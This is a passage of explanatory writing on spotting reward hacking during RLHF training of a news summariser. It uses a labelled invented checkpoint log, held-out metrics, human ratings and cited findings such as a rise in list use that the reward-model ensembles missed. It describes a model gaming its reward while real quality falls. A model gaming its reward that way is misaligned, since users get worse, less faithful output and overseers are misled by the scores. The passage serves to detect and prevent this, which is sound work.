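None of these methods guarantees that quality will keep rising, so designers still have to decide which checkpoint to use. The invented log below is for a model that summarises news articles. The training reward is a reward model's score, and the related metric is the score from a second reward model trained on the same preferences. The unrelated metric is the share of the summary's claims that the article supports. People also rate 100 summaries from 1 to 7 at each checkpoint.

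| Step | Training reward | Related metric | Unrelated metric | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 78% | 4.2 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 84% | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 83% | 5.0 |
| 400 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 71% | 4.3 |

The training reward and the related metric are both highest at step 400, where people rate the summaries hardly better than at the start. After step 100, the related metric rises more slowly than the reward, but without the other columns this would look like ordinary diminishing returns. Eisenstein and colleagues found a real case of this, in which an evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward models revealed less reward hacking than PaLM 2 did, a Google language model not trained on those preferences.

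The unrelated metric is highest at step 100 and the human rating at step 200, but neither difference is strong evidence that one checkpoint is better. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the difference between two averages of 100 ratings has a standard error of about 0.17. The rating gap of 0.1 between steps 100 and 200 could therefore easily be chance, while the drop of 0.7 by step 400 is about four standard errors. Steps 100 and 200 are both reasonable choices, but step 100 is safer if the model will face prompts unlike those in the test, because training has usually changed the model less by then.

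An unrelated metric can also fall when nothing is wrong, as BLEU did in Shu and colleagues' Japanese translations, so a fall is a better reason to collect human ratings than to stop training automatically. Human ratings are expensive, so it makes sense to collect them where the automatic measures begin to diverge, which in this log is between steps 100 and 400.

Good held-out metrics cover the ways a given reward is likely to fail. Length is an obvious candidate, and other simple counts can help. Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles missed the spread of lists, but a program that counted lists would have caught it long before their share reached 50%, up from 8%. Simple counts could also catch copied text and missing numbers. But they only catch failures that someone has thought of, so reading a sample of the output is still necessary.

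Other warning signs come from the models themselves. The self-internalisation gap uses the language model's own probabilities, while *InfoRM* (2024) looks for over-optimised answers in the reward model's internal representation of the text. Both are cheaper than human ratings, but designers have to check them against those ratings before relying on them for a new task.

Choosing the best checkpoint is itself a mild form of optimisation. If 30 checkpoints are equally good and their average ratings have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.12, the highest average will be about 0.25 points too high by chance. The same selection inflates the peak scores in the dropout experiments, which also had about 30 evaluations per run. Designers can avoid this bias by choosing the checkpoint with one set of prompts and raters and measuring its quality with another.
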